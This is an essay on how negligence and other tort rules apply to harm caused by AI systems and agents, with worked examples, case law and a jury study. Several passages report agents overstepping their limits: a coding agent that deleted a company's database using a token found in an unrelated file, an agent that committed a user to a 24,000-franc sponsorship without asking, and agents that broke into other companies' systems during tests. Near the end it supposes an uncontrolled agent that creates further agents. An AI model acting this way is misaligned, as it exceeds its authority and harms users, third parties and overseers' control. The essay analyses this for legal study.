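Causation can also be hard to prove because an AI system's output may vary from one run to the next. Suppose an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, and the claimant argues that the deployer should have made it compare each invoice with the purchase order. The agent might have paid the right supplier on another run without the comparison, or the wrong one even with it. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT's barristers think experiments can help, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails.

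An expert could run the agent 100 times on the same invoice with the comparison and 100 times without it. If it pays the wrong supplier in 30 runs without the comparison and 10 with it, and the comparison never spoils a run that would have gone well, the chance that it would have prevented the wrong payment is

(30 − 10) / 30 = 67%.

The claimant would probably succeed. If the comparison showed wrong payments falling only to 18, the figure would be 40% and the claim would probably fail. The expert needs the same model version, instructions and data, but the developer may have withdrawn that version long before the trial. English judges are also wary of deciding causation on statistics alone, as Supreme Court justices made clear in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a case about asbestos.

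### A review that works 40% of the time

Suppose a consultancy skips its review of an AI-drafted report, and a false sales figure leads the client to pay £100,000 too much for a small company. Tests show that a reasonable review would have caught the figure 40% of the time. The client must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a reasonable review would more likely than not have prevented the loss. At 40% the client gets nothing, and at 60% it would get the whole £100,000. If the law instead compensated for the lost chance of a correction, the client would get £40,000 at 40% and £60,000 at 60%.

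The difference is clearer across 100 such clients, each with the same loss.

| Chance that a review catches the error | Loss that reviews would have prevented | Damages on the balance of probabilities | Damages for the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £4 million | £0 | £4 million |
| 60% | £6 million | £10 million | £6 million |

Damages for a lost chance match the harm caused by skipping the reviews. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a firm whose reviews usually miss the error could skip them all and never pay damages. The client's best argument under that rule is that reasonable care required more than one check. If the reviewer would have caught 40% of such errors and software 30%, and their misses are unrelated, the two checks together would have caught 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%, which is more than half.

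English courts would probably apply the all-or-nothing rule here. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed for five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. The trial judge found a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability and awarded a quarter of the full damages for it, but the House of Lords awarded nothing for the disability.

Courts do compensate for a lost chance when the outcome depended on what a third party would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn a client about a risk in a purchase. The client had to prove that it would have tried to negotiate better terms, but only a real chance that the seller would have agreed. Suppose the consultancy's client proves that a review would have caught the false figure and that the client would then have asked for a lower price. If there was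 a 40% chance that the seller would have agreed, the client recovers 40% of the reduction. Some American states go further in medical cases. Massachusetts, for example, has awarded damages for a reduced chance of survival since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

### Inferring carelessness, and missing records

Sometimes a claimant cannot say what the organisation did wrong. A court may still infer carelessness from the event itself if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, such events do not ordinarily happen when people take proper care, and the defendant offers no explanation. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The classic English statement comes from *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), in which bags of sugar fell from a crane onto a customs officer.

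A false answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of carelessness, because language models make mistakes even when developers and deployers are careful. An invented book cited in a finished report is much stronger evidence, because anyone who looked it up would ordinarily have caught the error. The court can infer that nobody checked without understanding how the model works.

The organisation can rebut the inference with evidence of its precautions. In *Ward v Tesco Stores* (1976), a shopper slipped on spilt yoghurt, and the supermarket lost because it could not show that the accident would have happened even with a proper system for dealing with spills. An organisation without records of its checks may lose for the same reason.

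Missing records can also help the claimant on causation. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had never measured the noise on its ships as it should have, so there was no direct evidence of how much noise a crew member had been exposed to. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence benevolently, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's breach has made the facts hard to prove. According to Mandagere, the UKJT would extend this to an application developer that should have ensured certain inputs were recorded but did not.

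Even where the organisation had a duty to keep the record, the claimant needs some evidence that the court can view favourably. An invoice agent's missing log would make a claimant's simulation more persuasive, but the log's absence alone would not prove that a comparison with the purchase order would have worked. American federal courts apply a stricter test to electronic records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost. They may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, but only if the party meant to keep them from its opponent.

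### Several causes, and an autonomous one

The "but for" test can fail to settle causation even when records are complete. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the workers' cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. The UKJT's barristers suggest that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to do something similar. But A&O Shearman notes that the courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. It would also be a poor fit for many AI cases, because an expert can often investigate the cause by rerunning the system, which was not possible with the workers' cancer.

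Even if a court extended *Fairchild*, the claimant might not recover full damages. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that ruling only for mesothelioma, the cancer in *Fairchild*.

A separate doctrine, material contribution to damage, covers several wrongdoers who together cause a harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, it applies when no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a general principle. The barristers Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, see no reason why it should not apply to AI. They give the example of two waste plants, one run by people and one using an AI system, which both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river and together push pollution above a threshold.

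The two-plant example does not quite show why the doctrine is needed. If neither plant's waste was enough alone, the harm would not have happened without both, and the ordinary but-for test works. A better example is a bank that refuses a loan whenever at least two of three data companies flag an applicant. If carelessness at all three companies leads their AI systems to flag the same woman by mistake, each company can truthfully say that she would have been refused without its mistake. The doctrine stops all three from escaping liability this way. It would not help the client whose consultancy skipped a review, because that client has only one wrongdoer to blame.

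The court must also decide whether a later event broke the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm. An adult's free and deliberate act often does. The barristers compare an autonomous AI system with a child. Mandagere explains that a child's acts usually do not break the chain, even when deliberate. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left his horses unattended in a busy street, a boy threw a stone at them, and they bolted and injured a policeman who tried to stop them. The driver's employer was liable because a child's mischief was one of the dangers of leaving the horses there. Similarly, a retailer could not avoid liability by pointing out that its AI refund agent had "decided" to refuse a valid claim.

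The comparison with children works less well as AI systems become more capable, because children grow into adults who can answer for their own acts, while an AI system with an adult's abilities still cannot be sued. If courts treated its decisions like an adult's, some victims would have nobody to claim from. The UKJT's view of more autonomous systems is not entirely settled. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman adds that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops. Whittaker reports that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse by outsiders unless the AI was obviously dangerous.

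A developer may also blame the professional who failed to catch its system's error. A Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), limits one version of this argument. The UKJT cites it on dividing responsibility between doctors and suppliers. A manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture, and it argued that the patient's surgeon might not have passed on a warning anyway. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the patient did not have to prove that the surgeon would have passed it on. The case does not bind English courts, but the same reasoning might defeat an AI developer that hid a known weakness from hospitals and then argued that radiologists would have ignored a warning.

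### When the victim was careless too

Mishcon de Reya gives the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages because the driver was partly to blame. The barristers Bishop and Richards-Gaskin think a reduction is more likely in commercial cases, where the user might have ignored the instructions supplied with a system or failed to step in when errors first appeared. They say that much will also depend on how far the user verified the output.

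If a company's finance team notices that an AI bookkeeping service has recorded some invoices twice but leaves it running for another month, the company should expect its damages for that month's losses to be reduced. A self-employed plumber who never notices the error should recover a larger share of his losses. The reduction depends on what each could reasonably have spotted, so a business with no accounting knowledge could also have a good argument against one.

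American states vary much more. In a few, victims who were even slightly at fault get nothing. Most others reduce the damages, though many bar the claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

The states also differ on whether one defendant must pay another's share. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 10% at fault, an AI company 20%, and a user with no money 70%. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim receives $20,000. Under joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover everything owed from any one defendant, the AI company must pay $90,000.

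### Sharing the bill among defendants

England also applies joint and several liability when two defendants are liable for the same damage. A defendant that pays can claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, and the court decides what share is fair. If an NHS trust pays an injured patient £500,000 and a court holds the developer of its diagnostic tool 60% responsible, the trust can recover £300,000 from the developer. If the developer is insolvent, the trust bears that cost and the patient still receives the full £500,000.

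The developer must have been liable to the patient. According to Mandagere, the UKJT thinks a developer may owe the patient a duty if it should have known that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. A company that built only the underlying general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, especially for a use it could not foresee. A&O Shearman notes, with some surprise, that developers may be more likely to assume a duty if they have issued updates to address risks. This could discourage useful updates, but a developer that withheld them would risk breaching any duty it already owed.

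Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, divides fault between developers and deployers according to "their relative fault for the violation". This rule covers only claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws, so a client who lost money on an invented citation could not use it.

A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a landlord rejected tenants using a scoring tool sold only for approving car loans, the developer would have a strong defence. If the developer had marketed the tool to landlords, a court would have to compare the developer's fault in building it with the landlord's fault in using it. The act contains no method for turning that comparison into percentages.

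### Liability caps, indemnities and insurance

The Colorado act also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. A deployer's promise to cover a developer's costs can still stand if the developer met its documentation duties and the deployer used the product in an unintended way. The act also lets both companies claim on their insurance.

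Elsewhere, the division of the loss depends more on contracts. Software vendors often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and large AI developers have used similar caps in their standard business terms. Under such a cap, a consultancy that pays £30,000 a year for an AI system and owes a client £400,000 because of the system's error could recover at most £30,000 from the developer, even if the developer was mostly to blame. The Unfair Contract Terms Act can make an unreasonable cap ineffective, but English courts are reluctant to strike down a cap when the business could have negotiated a better one.

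An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The best-known ones in this field, which Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, cover copyright claims over AI output but not a client's loss from relying on a false statement.

A&O Shearman describes companies that build applications on other companies' models as a "squeezed middle". Customers may hold these companies liable for errors, leaving them with losses that they cannot recover from the model's developer. Many deployers have the same problem.

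Insurance may not cover the remaining loss. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A consultancy with that clause could lose its cover even if an employee used a chatbot only for a minor task, such as formatting footnotes.

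Insurers choose whether to include AI exclusions, and some now sell separate cover for AI errors. An organisation therefore has to read its policy, including the definition of AI, which may be wide enough to cover ordinary office software. English solicitors have had better protection because their regulator sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance and allows only listed exclusions, which have not included AI.

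### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

American juries usually decide each party's percentage of fault, and they may be tempted to blame the AI itself. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how jurors' division of blame changes when they learn that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. The final sample was 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers taught them simplified versions of the tests for carelessness, causation and foreseeability, then gave each of them two of four short scenarios in which a victim lost $100,000.

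- A man shares fake recordings of an influencer pleading for rescue, one of them made with AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's advice to see a doctor. He follows its diet plan together with a friend's suggestion to fast, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The system's developer trains it on the text, other users extract long passages, and the author loses a book deal.
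- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. It deletes a neighbouring business's records from the server they share.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned the system some fault at least once. Participants blamed the system in about 40% of answers about the leaked novel and 37% about the deleted records, but less often for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the diet plan (10%), where the AI company had not caused the harm. People who attributed more thought or feeling to the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the system in the scenarios.

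The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three participants who had first given identical answers about the leaked novel reassigned the system's 15% share of the fault in quite different ways.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
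| One gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One kept the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One gave more to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The researchers define "blame leakage" as the system's share of the blame going to the victim or the user instead of the company. If the company is expected to absorb that whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73%). The blame moved to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. But this measure also counts answers that kept the other parties' shares in the same proportion to one another. Measured against a proportional division, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This is the better figure unless one already believes the company should answer for everything its system does.

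The study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts. Participants also read only one paragraph per case, without witnesses, lawyers' arguments or discussion with other jurors, any of which might change how a real jury divides fault. Courts do not normally offer jurors the AI system as a party to blame, so real jurors may never form the view that these participants had to revise.

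The study also cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, because the same company was both in every scenario. An organisation that uses someone else's AI is closer to the users in the study, such as the restaurant owner. If the results hold in real trials, such organisations could have to pay damages for some of the blame that jurors would rather place on the AI.

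In the last phase, participants learned how their percentages of fault would affect the damages, and they had an on-screen calculator. A third learned only rules under which each party's share changes gradually. The others learned one rule with a sudden cut-off, such as a victim with any fault receiving nothing, or a defendant with at least 51% of the fault having to pay the other defendant's share too. Those who learned a cut-off rule moved a party across the cut-off in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that had not learned about the cut-offs.

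None of the four cut-off rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who explained why they had crossed the cut-off did not acknowledge the rule. One raised the AI company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the novel would be safe. The scenario did not suggest this.

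Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Victims could then recover in full from an AI company even if jurors had shifted some blame from its system to a user who cannot pay. The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim. The researchers also infer that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make an AI company pay, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because participants were not told which defendants had money.

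## Whether negligence is the right rule for AI agents

Suppose a company stores files for other businesses and uses an AI agent to delete duplicates. The company tested the agent on thousands of files, its staff review a sample of the deletions every week, and deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days. The agent mistakes an architect's new survey of a building for a copy of an older one and deletes it. The architect notices six weeks later and pays £20,000 for another survey. The storage contract promises only reasonable care, so the architect must prove that the company was careless, which it probably was not.

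Agents sometimes delete data that people need. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent that deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. A court might well find carelessness, because the agent had access to far more than its task required. The architect's case is a better test of negligence law, because there may be nobody to blame.

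### The case for leaving the law alone

Much of the case for keeping ordinary negligence comes from the UKJT's Legal Statement, although Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the drafters deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be. The Legal Statement finds no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to harm from AI. English courts have adapted negligence to earlier technologies by comparing each new problem with ones they had already decided. Lavy adds that in most real examples the cause of the harm is somebody's decision to use AI, or not to use it. A court can judge that decision as it would any other.

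A negligence rule also gives the storage company a reason to take reasonable precautions, because the company pays nothing for accidents that those precautions would not have prevented. The standard of care can rise without new legislation. Once several storage companies' agents have confused two surveys of the same building, careful companies will test for that mistake, and courts will expect companies to do so.

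### Losses that careful companies cause

When nobody is at fault and product liability does not apply, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the UKJT (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The architect would therefore bear the £20,000 loss. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

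That objection is incomplete, because careful drivers also injure people and the law mostly accepts it. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst argued that AI is different because it turns errors that used to be somebody's fault into statistical certainties built into the technology, so injured people will regularly lose their claims. A clerk who deleted the survey without comparing the dates would have been careless, and the company would have had to pay. By giving the clerk's job to an agent, the company has passed the cost of such mistakes to its customers.

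Selbst wrote mainly about tools that assist people, such as doctors, financial advisers and drivers of partly automated cars. He pointed out that users cannot predict which errors a tool will make and have limited attention for supervising it. The tool may also add new security weaknesses to their decisions, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Courts usually learn over time what careful use of a new technology looks like, but Selbst doubted they would with systems nobody can interpret.

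He now looks too pessimistic on that last point. Published tests compare how often different agents misbehave, so a court can judge a company's choice of agent without knowing why the agent made a particular mistake. But practice is still largely unsettled on matters such as how long to keep deleted files. The architect's expert could say 90 days and the company's expert 30, and neither could point to an established custom.

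Even when a company has been careless, the victim may be unable to prove it. New Law Journal's *Common law solutions to AI problems* lists this among the areas that the UKJT's statement leaves uncertain. According to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), Ian Jeffery, the chief executive of the Law Society, has called for it to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. Lavy considers the gap in proving causation more theoretical than real, because courts found a way round it in the mesothelioma cases. The courts' solution does not help the architect, who already knows what caused the loss.

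Herbosch reports that many scholars think AI's opacity and unpredictability make existing liability rules inadequate, a view he calls technological exceptionalism. The architect's case does not depend on that view, because it would be just as hard to win against a careful company if the agent were perfectly transparent.

### Judging what the agent did

One alternative keeps the test of reasonableness but applies it to the agent's act instead of the company's precautions. Ryan Abbott, an expert whom the UKJT's drafters later consulted, proposed such a rule in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a supplier could prove that its autonomous system was safer than a reasonable person, the supplier would be liable only when the system did something a reasonable person would not have done. Abbott meant this to encourage safer automation, since he assumed that suppliers would otherwise face strict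 liability for defective products. Once such systems were clearly safer than people and practical to use, he would judge both systems and people by the conduct of other systems.

Under the first test, the agent's supplier would pay because a reasonable clerk would have noticed that the two surveys had different dates. Under the second, an expert could give the same files to other agents. The supplier would pay if nearly all of them kept the new survey, and the architect would lose if most deleted it. Under either test, the architect would not have to find a careless decision made inside another company.

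In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. AI agents do not have intentions as people do, so a company could avoid those rules by using one. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards such as reasonable care to what AI does, and make the people and organisations behind it responsible for meeting them. They argue that nobody should owe less care because they gave a job to software instead of a person. On that principle the storage company could be liable too, since it would have been liable for a clerk.

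In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an agent's observable features as evidence about the people who built and used it. They treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A court might ask, for example, whether the agent had any mechanism for comparing two files before deleting one. This approach is closer to ordinary negligence, because liability still depends on human choices.

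The best objection to comparing agents with people is that they make different mistakes. Suppose clerks wrongly delete ten files in every 100,000 and the agent wrongly deletes two, both of which any clerk would have kept. The agent is five times safer, yet its supplier would pay for both files. Abbott's supporters can reply that paying for two losses costs less than paying for ten, so the rule still favours the safer system.

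Comparing agents with one another has a more serious weakness. Many agents run on the same few models and may make the same mistakes. If all of them would have deleted the survey, none would fail the test. A judge could reply, as Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt precautions. But the judge would then have to decide what precautions people should have taken, and the test was supposed to avoid that question.

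### Treating the agent as an employee

In the UKJT's view, companies are not vicariously liable for their AI systems in the way they are for their employees. Mihailis Diamantis argued in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law should treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. Otherwise, he warned, companies could reduce their liability by replacing staff with software. Anat Lior drew a similar analogy in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020).

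The storage company controls its agent and benefits from it, so it would pay the £20,000 if a clerk would have been careless to make the same deletion. But if the architect had uploaded the new survey under the old one's name and date, a careful clerk might have deleted it too, and the architect would get nothing.

This rule would be hard to apply when an agent goes beyond its task. In *Morrison*, the employer was not liable because the auditor was pursuing a private vendetta, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an agent. If the company could define the agent's job as deleting true duplicates and nothing else, every mistaken deletion would fall outside the job and the rule would protect nobody. However, courts already refuse to let employers define a job so narrowly, as they did with the bus company in *Limpus*. They could treat anything an agent does with the access its deployer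 gave it as part of its job.

As a rule for deployers, this is the most attractive of the alternatives, because it restores the protection customers had when a person did the job. Introducing it would probably require legislation, since it contradicts the UKJT's account of current English law.

### Strict liability and how much the agent does

David Vladeck argued in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) for strict liability when driverless cars crash for reasons nobody can explain. Manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, and the parties would avoid the expense of arguing about fault. Under such a rule for AI agents, the architect would only need to prove that the agent deleted the survey and that replacing it cost £20,000.

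Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) sets out an economic argument for strict liability. In principle, both rules give a company a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. But under negligence, a company that takes those precautions pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding how much of the activity to do. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so a company using an AI agent has a reason to consider how often it runs the agent as well as how carefully.

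Suppose that, even with every worthwhile precaution, one run in 2,000 permanently deletes something, costing a customer £20,000. Each run therefore costs customers £10 on average. The more often the company runs the agent, the more it saves on storage. These figures are all invented and are for a 30-day month.

| How often the agent runs | Runs | Company's saving | Customers' expected loss | Saving minus loss |
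|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 4 | £1,000 | £40 | £960 |
| Daily | 30 | £2,500 | £300 | £2,200 |
| Hourly | 720 | £4,000 | £7,200 | –£3,200 |

Under negligence, a careful company keeps everything its AI agent saves and does not pay for the losses the agent causes customers. It therefore runs the agent every hour, even though this costs customers more than it saves the company. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for those losses, so it would run the agent daily. A judge could in theory decide that hourly runs were careless, but would need to know what each extra run was worth to the company, and courts usually consider how somebody did something rather than how often.

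The argument for strict liability is weaker when customers know the risk, because they could demand a lower price from a company that ran its agent every hour, or move their files elsewhere. It is strongest when the agent harms strangers or customers who cannot find out how often it runs. Strict liability also gives customers less reason to keep their own copies of their files, unless courts reduce damages for those who should have kept them. Shavell showed that neither negligence nor strict liability gives both sides the right incentive to choose how much of an activity to do.

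Strict liability can also discourage useful work. A hospital whose agent reminds patients about appointments would pay for every harmful mistake, while most of the benefit would go to the patients, so it might use the agent too little. But employers already pay for harm their employees carelessly cause, even when the employers are not at fault, and this has not stopped hospitals from hiring nurses.

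Whether the deployer or the developer should be liable depends partly on which problem the rule should solve. The storage company decides how often the agent runs, so Shavell's argument favours making it liable, as the deployer. If the main problem is that the agent confuses similar surveys, the case for holding the developer liable is stronger, because it can correct the fault for every customer at once. A victim would find it simplest to claim from the deployer, which could then seek a share of the damages from the developer.

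Vos objects that the European Union's strict liability for defective software will cause confusion, because it is hard to tell when an online service counts as a product. This is a good criticism of the EU's distinction between products and services, but a rule covering anyone who deploys an agent would not need that distinction. The EU directive also would not help the architect, because the survey was for work.

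*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes another proposal, by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, which borrows from medieval English law on animals. They would classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and its owner would have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. A high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull and would need closer regulation.

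The storage agent looks like a Pomeranian, so the company would apparently pay for the survey. But an agent's risk depends on what it can access. The same software could be harmless in an archive of old newsletters and dangerous in a hospital's records. Each use of an agent would therefore need its own classification, and companies would need to know it before they started.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

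Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a standard of care for developers that concerns an agent's design. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. They fit their plans to one another's, respond to what the others do, and know that they share a goal. Yao does not claim that AI agents can do this, only that users often behave as if they could. An agent would meet the Reasonable Agent Standard if its design enforced four kinds of check:

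1. Before a high-risk act, the agent must describe it and get the user's confirmation. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
2. When the agent makes a recommendation that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long tasks, the system must periodically check that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
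4. The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident logs of what the agent did and what the user approved.

One of Yao's examples shows why the first check matters. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Coding agents already ask for approval before some technically risky steps. Yao wants agents to ask at legally important moments too, such as before they commit someone's money.

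In the architect's case, the agent deleted the survey as a way of carrying out the task the company had set. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor, where the person who sets the goal is not normally liable for the contractor's methods. The deletion would have needed confirmation because it affected a customer, even though the company could recover the file for 30 days. If the agent could delete customers' files without asking, liability would fall mainly on the developer, or on whoever had set it up that way. A company that had knowingly switched off the confirmations might share that liability. If an agent abandoned its task altogether, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable.

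An advantage of this standard is that a court can check whether a system asks for confirmation and keeps logs, without assessing error rates. Yao would also treat missing logs as evidence against whoever controlled them.

The obvious objection is that people soon stop reading requests for confirmation. Yao accepts that this may happen and that nobody has yet tested the standard. Restricting confirmation to high-risk acts would help in many businesses, but this company's agent constantly deletes customers' files, and nearly every deletion would count as high-risk. The company would do better to ask only about unusual files, and a court would then have to decide whether it had chosen them sensibly.

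The comparison with contractors is also doubtful. The law can excuse the person who hires a contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, although the developer may know nothing about the files or the customer. If an employee had looked at the survey and reasonably approved the deletion, the agent could have met the standard and the architect might still get nothing. Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds may compensate victims better when the liable party cannot pay.

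### Autonomy and the August 2026 debate

Greater autonomy may well move liability towards developers, which is how Pinsent Masons reads the UKJT's statement. The less a user directs each step, the more the result depends on the design. But in the passage the firm quotes, the UKJT considers "a developer and/or deployer" highly likely to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The UKJT adds that much depends on how far somebody supervised the system or should have done. Supervision is usually the deployer's job, so greater autonomy does not give deployers a general exemption from liability.

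Many agents are general-purpose models that another company has adapted to a task. Since the model's original developer is less likely to owe a duty, the shift towards developers may reach only the company that turned the model into a file-deleting agent. If the storage company adapted the model itself, it would be both developer and deployer. If it bought a finished agent, it would still be responsible for choosing it, setting its permissions and monitoring it.

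In the summer of 2026, several leading developers reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. By August, lawyers were debating who should pay. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that experts think civil claims would most likely depend on negligence, and that break-ins will become easier to call foreseeable if they become more frequent. The main federal anti-hacking statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person directing it, which is the kind of gap that worries Ayres and Balkin.

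Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while standards of reasonable practice are still developing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But that example is only partly encouraging, because software makers have often used contract terms to avoid paying for insecure products.

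Lior argues that courts do not always need to examine how an AI system works internally to find fault. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court may be able to draw a similar inference when an agent gets into a stranger's computer network, because the developer controlled the test and should have kept the agent contained. The inference is weaker for the deleted survey, since even a careful company's agent will sometimes delete the wrong file.

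Lior also thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The break-ins were a poor test of how to divide that responsibility, because the developers were running their own agents. The break-ins may not lead to a ruling soon either. The head of Hugging Face, one of the companies affected, said he had no plans to sue, although more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in there.

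Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The Harvard group calls a dangerous system with no accountable owner a "wolf". An agent that earned its own money and created further agents could be one. Neither negligence nor strict liability would help its victims, because both need a defendant. Victims would need a compensation fund, or insurance that somebody had to buy before releasing the agent.
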